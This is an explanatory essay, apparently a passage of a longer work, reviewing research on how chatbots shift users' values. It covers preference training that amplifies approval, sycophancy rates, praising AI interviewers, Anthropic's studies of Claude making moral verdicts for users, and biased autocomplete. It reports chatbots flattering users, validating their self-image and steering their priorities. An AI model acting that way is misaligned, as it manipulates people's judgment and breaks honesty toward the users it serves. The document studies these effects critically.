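A client might say, "I like a drink with my friends, but I hated missing my daughter's birthday." The counsellor could reflect either half. In motivational interviewing, she would usually choose the birthday, ask to hear more about it, and perhaps praise the client's concern for his daughter. Later she summarises his reasons for changing, which practitioners call "change talk", back to him. The idea is that people find arguments for change more convincing when they hear themselves make them.

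In 2010, Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers tested whether counsellors can get clients to produce change talk. Within a single session with students who were worried about their drinking, the counsellors alternated between trying to draw out change talk and exploring the drinking without favouring either side. The students produced more change talk when the counsellors were trying to draw it out. Because the counsellors changed their approach and the students' talk changed with it, this is much better evidence of influence than Truax could get from a single therapy. We can't tell from the study how much the students drank afterwards.

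Motivational interviewing is easiest to defend when the client has come to change something and the counsellor is open about helping them do it. The teacher hasn't decided whether she wants the promotion. She might write, "I'd like more say in how the school is run, but I'd miss my pupils." If the chatbot answered only, "You want a bigger say," it would be using the counsellor's technique to push her towards the promotion. Counsellors can also use the method neutrally, for decisions with no agreed right answer.

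### How approval gets into a chatbot

Nobody has to tell a chatbot to be approving. The scores that guide its training often come from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, a second program that gives each answer a score, r. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers are equally useful but only A praises the user, and that people choose A 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so A scores about 0.41 more than B. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, the ideal result of training is to make the odds of praise

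e^(0.41/β)

to 1, where β is a setting that limits how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.2, the odds are about 7.6 to 1, and the chatbot gives the praising answer 88% of the time. A slight preference among the people comparing answers has become a strong habit in the chatbot. Real training also rewards other qualities, which can pull the other way.

Many people would want an AI that helps them reflect to be warm, but training a chatbot to be warm seems to make it more likely to tell people what they want to hear. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on relationship advice, cites research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warm and empathic were also more sycophantic.

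### How often chatbots agree, and what it does to people

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely because researchers count different things. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test with medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. After the user disagreed, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Most of the other sycophantic cases were changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which a user would often welcome. According to a 2024 figure in *Sweet Talkers*, models changed their answer 46% of the time when someone simply asked, "Are you sure?"

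Unlike the teacher's question, these tests have correct answers. Social sycophancy is closer to her case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy as excessive validation of the way users want to see themselves. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did.

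In experiments in *SWAY* (2026), models were much more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. People reflecting on their values mostly write first-person statements. "I think I care most about influence" is therefore likely to attract more agreement than "Do people like me care most about influence?"

Newer models may do better than these figures. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it has not disappeared.

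*A Rational Analysis* summarises experiments in which people who talked to an agreeable AI became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes. They also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. Yet they thought the sycophantic answers were better and were more willing to use such a system again. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic AI became less willing to make up with the other person.

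*A Rational Analysis* treats the growing certainty as a sampling problem. An agreeable AI tends to supply evidence that fits what the user already thinks, and the user takes it for a fair sample. Suppose that 80% of the episodes in the teacher's career would fit the idea that she mainly values influence if the idea were true, and 40% if it were false. Three fitting episodes picked at random should move her from even odds to

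(0.8 / 0.4)³ = 8 to 1

in favour of the idea. But if the chatbot goes looking for episodes that fit, it will find three either way, and they should not move her at all. She is likely to become more confident without learning anything about herself.

Researchers have also tested whether AI can shift the weight people give to particular values, mostly by changing which considerations people think about.

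### AI interviewers praise and human interviewers suggest

Research interviews are a good place to look for unwanted approval, because interviewers are supposed to find out what people think without changing it. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024), either GPT-4 Turbo or a fellow student interviewed university students about politics. The student interviewers had just heard a ten-minute talk on good interviewing. The rules for both forbade judging or suggesting answers, and research assistants checked every turn for violations.

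| What the coders compared | AI interviewer | Human interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 5 | 6 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Share of violations for judging an answer | 67% | 33% |
| Share of violations for suggesting an answer | 25% | 75% |
| Share of violations for failing to listen actively | 6% | 94% |
| All violations per interview | 72 | 64 |

The AI's judgments were typically encouraging, such as calling someone's definition of politics "quite insightful". Per interview, the AI judged answers about 2.4 times as often as the human interviewers did, and the humans suggested answers about 2.5 times as often as the AI did. The AI's interviews were longer, which explains some of the extra praise.

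Eleven interviews, conducted by a model from early 2024 and barely trained humans, can't establish how AI and human interviewers differ in general. But the result shows that an interviewer can avoid suggesting answers and still influence people by praising them. *SparkMe* (2026), which develops an AI interviewer, treats both suggestion and praise as leading. Its definition of leading questions includes introducing new content, building in assumptions, and evaluating what the person has said.

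People may not see praise as bias. In a later study with the same main title, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer above the scale's midpoint for being polite, motivating, clear and impartial. Respondents can judge only how impartial an interviewer seemed, because they can't tell from one interview whether it would have encouraged the opposite view just as warmly.

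In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at what an AI interviewer does turn by turn. A voice version of GPT-4o interviewed 15 people, mostly undergraduates, about their use of AI. In 27.1% of its 428 turns, it only acknowledged what the person had said. It restated an answer in another 7.0%, and asked for more detail or an example in just 4.9%. Participants who felt that the AI was listening pointed to the restatements. Others found its repeated "wow, that's interesting" hollow.

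Zhang and colleagues distinguish praising a person's contribution from endorsing a position. When one student talked about companies using AI to train staff, the bot said that these were great examples, which would encourage him to go on. It then added that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes", an opinion he had not expressed. The bot often did both in the same turn. Zhang and colleagues recommend encouraging people's effort without taking a side on their position. The teacher's chatbot could have thanked her for thinking it through without calling one of her wishes admirable.

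Even encouragement for effort can be selective if it comes only after some answers. Instructions may not prevent this. The researchers told the bot to ask one question at a time, but in 28.7% of the turns where it asked a question, it asked at least two.

In a newer randomized study, *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) assigned 41 students to text interviews with either a small AI model or a trained human, both instructed not to judge. The AI asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65% more text. Answers were almost always on topic in both groups, and the researchers detected no difference in how specific they were. But the study did not count how often each interviewer expressed approval, and an interviewer could do well on all these measures while encouraging some answers more than others.

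### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

Interview studies are small, and their participants aren't making decisions about their own lives. Anthropic can study such decisions in its records of people's conversations with Claude. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) analysed 308,210 conversations from February 2025 that called for some judgment. Claude mostly supported the values that users expressed, and often expressed the same ones itself, such as authenticity. It strongly resisted in only 3.0% of conversations, typically when users wanted something likely to break Anthropic's rules. When people asked for advice about relationships or their own well-being, Claude more often reframed what they had said. Supporting a stated value may be entirely appropriate, and the study did not follow what users said next.

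In a later study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of harm. They looked for distortion in what people believe, what they judge to be good or right, and what they do. They define a value judgment as distorted if it is not authentic to the person's own values, and they cite Rogers in support of the view that people have to discover those values for themselves.

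Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone who is wondering whether to quit a job and, after talking to Claude, gives more weight to titles or pay than to the creative fulfilment she really cares about. The teacher's case is very similar.

A transcript rarely shows what someone valued before the conversation, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they measured how far users let Claude make moral judgments or interpret their values for them. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest.

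| Potential for distorted value judgments | What the conversation looks like | How common |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values but stays in charge | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on Claude to say what is right or wrong | About 1 in 210 |
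| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 |

That is roughly 7,000 moderate and 700 severe cases in this one-week sample. Many involved the user's relationships. Claude called a partner toxic or manipulative, called the user's behaviour right or wrong, or told the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom argued with the answer. Anthropic concludes that people were giving up their judgment voluntarily and Claude was going along with it. That may be right, but an answer can do harm even when someone asks for it, as with the amytal interview Holly Ramona requested.

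Risk was highest in personal topics. Combining all three kinds of distortion, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, while a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5 to 6% for health and for society and culture, and close to zero for software development. It was also under 1% for education and careers, but that category made up about 38% of all conversations and presumably included a lot of homework, so the low rate is weak evidence about decisions like the teacher's.

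The rates do not measure steering. The teacher never asked Claude or any other chatbot to decide what she should value, so her conversation would probably count as "none" or "mild" even if selective praise had changed her conclusion. Someone who asks for a blunt opinion, thinks it over and rejects it can still appear among the riskier cases.

The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated a few ordinary conversations per thousand as severe, these errors could outnumber the real cases. The screening step also wrongly filtered out about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone to the second model.

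The researchers detected no case in the main sample in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. But they could have recognised one only if the user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation, which a person who had sincerely adopted Claude's values would have no reason to do. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether the same user thought differently a month later.

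Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were rated thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was below average when users showed signs of regretting a value judgment or an action, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Among these rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

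People who click these buttons are not typical users, and they were rating whole conversations. The study doesn't show whether they liked the verdicts or would have been just as happy with a more balanced reply. Still, a developer who trained a chatbot directly on the clicks would risk rewarding it for making people's judgments for them.

Anthropic's own preference model did not have such a strong bias. With Claude's help, the researchers wrote 360 test conversations that invited the AI to take over a user's judgment. They generated 32 possible replies to each and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. If the model tended to score replies that took over higher than the others, it should have picked them more often as the sets grew, and if it tended to score them lower, less often. Their share hardly changed. On this evidence, training with that preference model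 would neither teach a chatbot to take over people's value judgments nor stop one that already did.

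## How the choice of considerations shifts priorities

Without praise or advice, the teacher's chatbot would still have to choose what to talk about. When she asks what she should weigh, it names a few considerations out of dozens and puts one first. She replies to that one, and the chatbot's next question follows from her reply. Its selection can therefore shape the conversation even if everything it mentions is relevant.

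A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could tip a decision. Say that four considerations favour the promotion and four favour staying in the classroom, that all eight matter equally to her, and that each has an even chance of coming to mind when she thinks alone. On average she would think of two on each side. Now the chatbot brings up three for the promotion and one for the classroom, and the others still come to mind half the time:

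Promotion: 3 + (1 × 0.5) = 3.5

Classroom: 1 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.5

She now has more reasons to go than to stay, although the chatbot told her nothing false. Mentioning two considerations on each side would not guarantee balance either, because the chatbot could mention each one about the classroom once and then ask four questions about salary. If she judges how much she values influence by how much of the conversation was about it, her priorities will shift along with her view of the job.

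### Three chatbots with instructions not to recommend

Rahman and colleagues tested whether something like this happens in practice. They preregistered their experiment, recording their questions and planned analysis in advance. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit, in which people's own plans conflicted with what others wanted or needed from them. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job and their partner's preferred city. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for rent and for help caring for a younger sibling.

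In each of three rounds, participants read a new dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The first and third rounds involved no AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a control group. The chat groups talked to their model for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. All three models had the same instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without advocating any value, recommending an action or settling the dilemma. The control group read about 350 words of AI-written text under the same label and could not reply.

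Every conversation began with the same message, which asked for the main things worth weighing. The chatbot's first job was therefore to select considerations.

The questionnaire describes people with various aims, and respondents rate how much each one resembles them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Rahman and colleagues combined the ratings into a score that compares the personal half of Schwartz's circle with the social half:

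personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each name stands for a person's average rating in that group of values, and each multiplier is the number of descriptions in the group. A score of zero means equal weight on both halves, and a positive score means more weight on the personal half. Giving high ratings to everything does not raise the score, because the score is a difference.

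Suppose the teacher's ratings average 4.5 for openness, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4.2 for conservation and 5.0 for self-transcendence. Her personal half averages 4.07 and her social half 4.60, so her score is −0.53. If she then rated all three self-enhancement descriptions one point higher and changed nothing else, her score would rise by 0.43, to −0.10.

People's scores might drift during the session even without a conversation, so the researchers subtracted the control group's change:

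effect = (chat group after − chat group before) − (control group after − control group before)

The estimated effect for the ChatGPT group was 0.429, which is the change in its average score minus the change in the control group's. To illustrate with made-up averages, if the ChatGPT group rose from −0.40 to 0.14 and the control group rose from −0.40 to −0.29, the effect would be 0.54 − 0.11 = 0.43. First-round scores had a standard deviation of 0.837, so the estimated effect was 0.51 standard deviations. A shift of this size would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 70th percentile.

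| Chatbot | Shift towards personal focus, compared with control | In standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The differences between the three chatbots could be due to chance. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. People gave more weight to success, so concern for others counted for less by comparison, even though they did not report caring much less about others.

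By the third round, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared (−0.06 to 0.08 points). The chat groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27, and the control group's had risen by 0.11. The control group's rise accounts for about a third of the narrowing.

Participants also rated the AI on seven measures, including the quality of its replies, its likeability and how far they trusted it. All three chatbots scored above the midpoint on every measure. Together, the ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's priorities shifted, which could be due to chance. With 150 chat users, the study could have missed a modest link, but a developer relying on satisfaction ratings would probably not have detected this kind of influence.

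People's advice also shared more words and ideas with their own chat than with someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. But people who borrowed more from their chat did not change their priorities more, so the borrowing doesn't explain the change. Different people's advice did not become noticeably more alike.

### What the control group leaves open

The control group had also read AI-written text, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to reading, not the AI's whole effect. The text itself may have shifted people's priorities, and no group went through the second round without any AI.

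The text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the chatbots could raise new ones. People in the chat groups also had to put their thoughts into words, and they spent longer on the round, typically 12 to 14 minutes compared with nine. The choice of considerations is a plausible cause of the shift, but the other differences could also have produced it, and the experiment did not separate them.

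Rahman and colleagues suspect that the shift reflects a bias in the models, since earlier studies found that commercial models favour priorities common in rich Western countries, such as autonomy and achievement. The shift may also arise because a thinking partner naturally asks what the person in the dilemma wants, which could draw attention to personal goals whoever asks. If any competent counsellor would have produced the same shift, it wouldn't count as steering. An experiment with human facilitators could distinguish between these explanations.

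The participants advised on strangers' dilemmas. Someone deciding about her own job knows more about it and has more at stake, which could make her harder to influence or lead her to have longer and more frequent conversations. The researchers also did not score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether the shift in priorities changed anyone's advice.

### A second test of neutral instructions

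There is little evidence about other chatbots with neutral instructions. Rahman and colleagues say that such a chatbot can still shift preferences, citing *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* by Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025). In that study, 336 Americans rated on an eight-point scale whether the country should spend less or more on defence. They rated their view again after talking to a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or asked balanced questions.

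Support for spending fell by 0.44 points after people used the chatbot that favoured cuts and rose by 0.18 after they used the one that favoured increases. It also fell by 0.25 after they used the neutral chatbot, which looks like unintended influence. That drop was not reliably different from the 0.44-point drop.

But the fall in the neutral group's average preferred spending did not meet the strict statistical threshold that Wise and colleagues had set because they were running several tests. Their breakdown also implies that 24 people in this group raised their preferred spending and only 17 lowered it, so the average could only have fallen if the decreases were much larger than the increases. The study also had no group that answered twice without talking to a chatbot, so there is no baseline for the neutral group's change. The study gives a reason to test neutral chatbots further, but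 it is weak evidence that they influence people.

Wise and colleagues also report that some people moved away from the chatbot's position. Of 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts, 12 wanted more defence spending afterwards than before. But nine of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot also wanted more, so much of this apparent backlash may be the ordinary variation in people's answers when they are asked twice.

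### A chatbot that tried to change moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate influence. They recruited 54 people through the University of Hong Kong, later excluding one for incomplete data. Participants rated each of eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same case again.

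For four of the cases, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's rating. It pushed for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four cases, participants chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated all eight cases again about two weeks later.

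| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgment | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| None (unrelated chat) | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to move that way by themselves, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A person might rate the manager 4 on half of all days and 6 on the other half. The chatbot argues for leniency if she says 6 today and for strictness if she says 4, but her next rating will average 5 in both cases. The chatbot therefore seems to have moved her a point in the intended direction, even if she ignored it. The overall average for the unrelated chats wouldn't show this effect, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

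Teng and colleagues replied by splitting the comparison cases into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Ratings in neither set changed reliably over the five minutes, while ratings of the cases the chatbot had argued about did. This is good evidence that the immediate effect was more than regression to the mean. It doesn't show that the chatbot's arguments were responsible, because participants had only 13 seconds for their first rating, and five minutes of thinking about a case may have moderated a hasty answer. A chatbot that discussed the same cases without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

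The reply works less well for the two-week result. By then, the comparison cases first rated above 5 had fallen too, as expected from regression, while the ratings that the chatbot had pushed down had barely changed. Teng and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the persuasion lasted, and they describe the effect in the abstract as growing stronger. But if one set of ratings held steady while the other fell towards it, the difference between them shrank. To measure the remaining persuasion, they would need to compare the two sets from the first rating to the last, but their check covers only the two intervals separately.

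Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing a case and still like it, so asking participants directly whether they noticed would have been more informative. The study also measured judgments of particular acts, which may not reflect broader priorities, since a person can become more forgiving of one manager without caring any less about fairness.

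### Whether people follow the reasons or the recommendation

The teacher might change her mind because a chatbot gave her a reason she finds convincing, which is arguably a good use of the chatbot, or only because it favoured one option, which is deference. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to find out which happens.

Participants responded to everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a scale from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the considerate one.

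In the first study, 189 people in Britain read AI-written advice favouring one side. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read considerate advice. The effect was similar whether the label named ChatGPT or a philosopher as the source, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people asked an AI adviser for help with other problems before it advised them on the dilemma. Half of them got useless advice on those problems. For example, the adviser told one person whose teammates were not doing their share of the work to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated this adviser far lower than the good one, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much.

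The third study varied the reasons. A total of 663 people answered a dilemma, used the good adviser, and then saw it recommend the selfish option in one of three ways:

- With good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for.
- With no reasons, only a recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma.
- With absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

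The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.94 points towards the selfish option, while the one with absurd reasons moved them 6.93 points away from it. Adding good reasons did not reliably increase the recommendation's effect. Across the no-reasons and good-reasons groups together, the average answer went from 25.3 to 16.9. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation that seems good enough unless something in it is obviously wrong. They cite a 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues, which also found that adding a justification made no difference.

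The result is weaker than it first looks. If the two groups were of similar size, the averages imply that people given good reasons moved by about ten points and people given no reasons by about seven. The study may not have been able to detect a real difference that small. The version without reasons also repeated that the laptop would sell for $300 instead of $200, which is the main reason for selling it online, so readers may have supplied the argument themselves.

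In the thinking-partner experiment, Rahman and colleagues removed recommendations, which should have removed most of the deference that Landes and colleagues found. Priorities shifted anyway, so an AI that keeps its opinion to itself avoids one kind of influence but not all.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In a chat, the user can at least see which words are the chatbot's. An autocomplete tool suggests the next few words of the user's sentence, and if she accepts them, they become part of what she has said. Psychologists have long found that people's attitudes can move towards what they have written. A biased tool could therefore change what someone writes and, as a result, what she thinks.

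Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment, reported by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, in which people wrote about a public debate with an assistant that favoured one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did the attitudes they reported afterwards.

Two preregistered experiments followed, with 2,582 participants in total. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an early version of the work by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports that participants' writing and their later survey answers both moved towards the AI's position. Most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the published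 version in March 2026.

New information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift. According to Rahman and colleagues, the interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text. In their own study, a conversation likewise moved people more than a reading passage did, although their chatbots did not promote a side.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) examined how people write with tools that suggest text, drawing on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the work, leaving writers less room to develop their own ideas. They still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. They did control the final wording, but editing doesn't recover the ideas they might have had without the suggestions.

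A study listed in the US National Science Foundation's repository came closer to value reflection. In it, 200 people introduced themselves to others using an assistant whose suggestions favored one of three topics: interests, work or hospitality. The results suggest that favoring a topic in this way can change what people talk about. If the teacher described herself with a tool that kept offering phrases about work, she might say more about her career than she otherwise would.

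Warning people about the bias did not work in the autocomplete experiments. The researchers told some participants before they wrote and others afterwards. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

Awareness of bias can help in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who saw a chatbot as politically biased were less open to persuasion by it. The group that received the stronger treatment rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less. The results may differ because people can argue with a chatbot whose position they distrust, whereas an autocomplete suggestion appears as a possible sentence of their own. This is only a guess, since the studies also differed in topic and in how they raised the issue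 of bias.

People may keep using a tool even if they dislike what it does to their writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about political issues with and without AI, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were written with AI. With AI, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more positive. They objected to many of these distortions, yet preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. Röttger and colleagues could use the data to train models that reduced the distortions, but writers were then less willing to accept the text. A developer who goes by what users accept would have little reason to reduce the distortions, much as they would have little reason to reduce sycophancy.

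### How long the shifts last

Published estimates of how long such effects last range from a few minutes to at least two months. Landes and colleagues cite the longest, from a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues. In that study, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the reduction did not change significantly over the next two months.

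| Study | What shifted | Last check | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Next task, in the same session | No reliable difference from control |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgments of particular wrongs | 14 to 16 days | Changed ratings held, but some comparison ratings had moved the same way |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in conspiracy theories | Two months | No significant loss |

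Teng and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier finding that conformity to other people's opinions lasts no more than three days. They suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by humans, but the two studies' procedures were too different to support that comparison.

The studies also ended with different kinds of question. Teng and colleagues showed people the same eight cases again, so participants could remember what they had said or what the chatbot had argued. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma, which brought new considerations to mind. The shift in priorities may have faded with time, or it may have been tied to the dilemma people had discussed, in which case it could return whenever they thought about that dilemma again.

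How long a change lasts may also depend on whether it is a change in factual beliefs or in value priorities. Someone who learns a fact that undermines a conspiracy theory still knows it two months later. A person's value priorities depend more on what they are thinking about when they choose. Rahman and colleagues cite older research in which recently activated ideas influenced judgment only temporarily.

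A brief shift in priorities can have lasting results. The teacher might accept the job before the shift fades. A chatbot can also save her answers at the end of a conversation, as GROW does, and bring them up weeks later as her values. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile recorded straight after a conversation may partly reflect what the conversation made prominent. By the time the chatbot quotes the profile, her priorities may have returned to what they were before the conversation.

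## Accepting a summary of oneself, and what makes a value one's own

The teacher's chatbot concluded that she valued leadership and impact, and she thought this sounded right. GROW relies on the same kind of agreement when it asks a student whether to save her values. This agreement means little if people don't notice when a summary of their own answers is wrong. Psychologists have tested whether people notice by secretly changing their answers and handing them back.

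### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. A trial with a swap went like this:

1. The participant points to the face she finds more attractive.
2. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides one across to her. Using a hidden second card, he gives her the face she rejected.
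3. She picks it up, and he asks why she chose it.

Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) on the spot. The total rises to at most 26% if we include cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. They missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones.

The researchers named this failure choice blindness. Participants explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some mentioned a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone is describing her own choice. But some participants praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. They were evidently remembering the face they had picked, so people don't necessarily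 invent all their reasons.

### Reversed moral and political answers

Few people care much which of two strangers is better looking. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) ran a similar experiment on moral views. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came away, revealing reversed versions of two statements that they then turned back to and discussed. Their ratings were unchanged, so someone who had wanted to forbid surveillance now appeared to want it permitted.

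Participants corrected 44% of the reversals when the statements were general principles and 50% when they were current issues. Still, 69% of people accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unambiguously for the opposite of what they had just said. They were more likely to catch a reversal if they had given a strong rating, but they missed almost a third even when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching reversals than others.

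An experiment during Sweden's 2010 election was more like a chatbot's summary. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people how they meant to vote and had them rate 12 proposals on which the left and right coalitions disagreed. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form favouring the other coalition and stuck it over the first, changing about seven answers per person. When participants explained some of the altered answers, they corrected only 22% of those. The experimenter then added up the answers to show which coalition they favoured.

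The total favoured the wrong side for 92% of the participants, all of whom accepted it as their own. When they stated their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 16 points towards the false total on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points among 47 people with unaltered forms. One in ten switched firmly from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from decided to undecided. The headline figure of 48% open to changing sides is less impressive because it includes about 18% who were undecided from the start.

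About half of the people who resisted the false total mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. They had evidence about themselves that was not on the form. The teacher also has such evidence from years of choices about her work, but the chatbot's summary does not remind her of it.

The effect on voting may depend on the setting. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a version in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so someone can fail to object to a false answer without fully adopting it.

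### How much of the change lasts

The most careful evidence on later attitudes comes from *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018). In the first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university rated political proposals on a tablet. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale, and participants went over four answers, including those two, with an experimenter. Half the participants only read out their position, while the rest also gave reasons for it. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers.

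Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week. Where people had accepted an altered answer, 73% of their new ratings were on the opposite side from their original view at the first check. After a week, 41% were, compared with 12% where the software had not altered the answer.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people mostly accepted changes to views they were unsure of, and such views may drift anyway. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including those people corrected, with all the unaltered ones. Strandberg and colleagues' statistical model then still gives a modest shift of about 13 points on a 100-point scale after a few minutes and about 5 after a week.

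Accepted changes stuck better when people gave reasons for them. Giving reasons added about 10 points to the initial shift, and a second experiment with 232 people found the same pattern. A facilitator might check the summary by asking the teacher why leadership matters to her, which may help her spot a mistake. But if she misses the mistake, she will supply arguments for it and may find them convincing.

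Other work is consistent with this. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can come to like a swapped-in option more within seconds. But according to Strandberg and colleagues, Taya and Gupta's team found no effect a week later in its own experiment with faces. *Self-delivered misinformation* applied the method to people's reports of an event. When people didn't notice that an answer had been swapped, 68% of those answers had moved in the direction of the swap on a later memory questionnaire, while only 19% of the untouched answers had changed at all.

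### Why people trust the form

*Depolarizing American voters*, which gave voters false feedback about their answers, suggests that people infer what they think from the answers they appear to have given. This is usually sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person misreads a question or marks the wrong end of the scale in 2% of her answers, and that someone tampers with 0.1% of them. If an answer looks wrong to her, it is then 20 times as likely to be her own mistake as the result of tampering. In the Swedish election study, people who corrected an answer said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one participant suspected the researchers.

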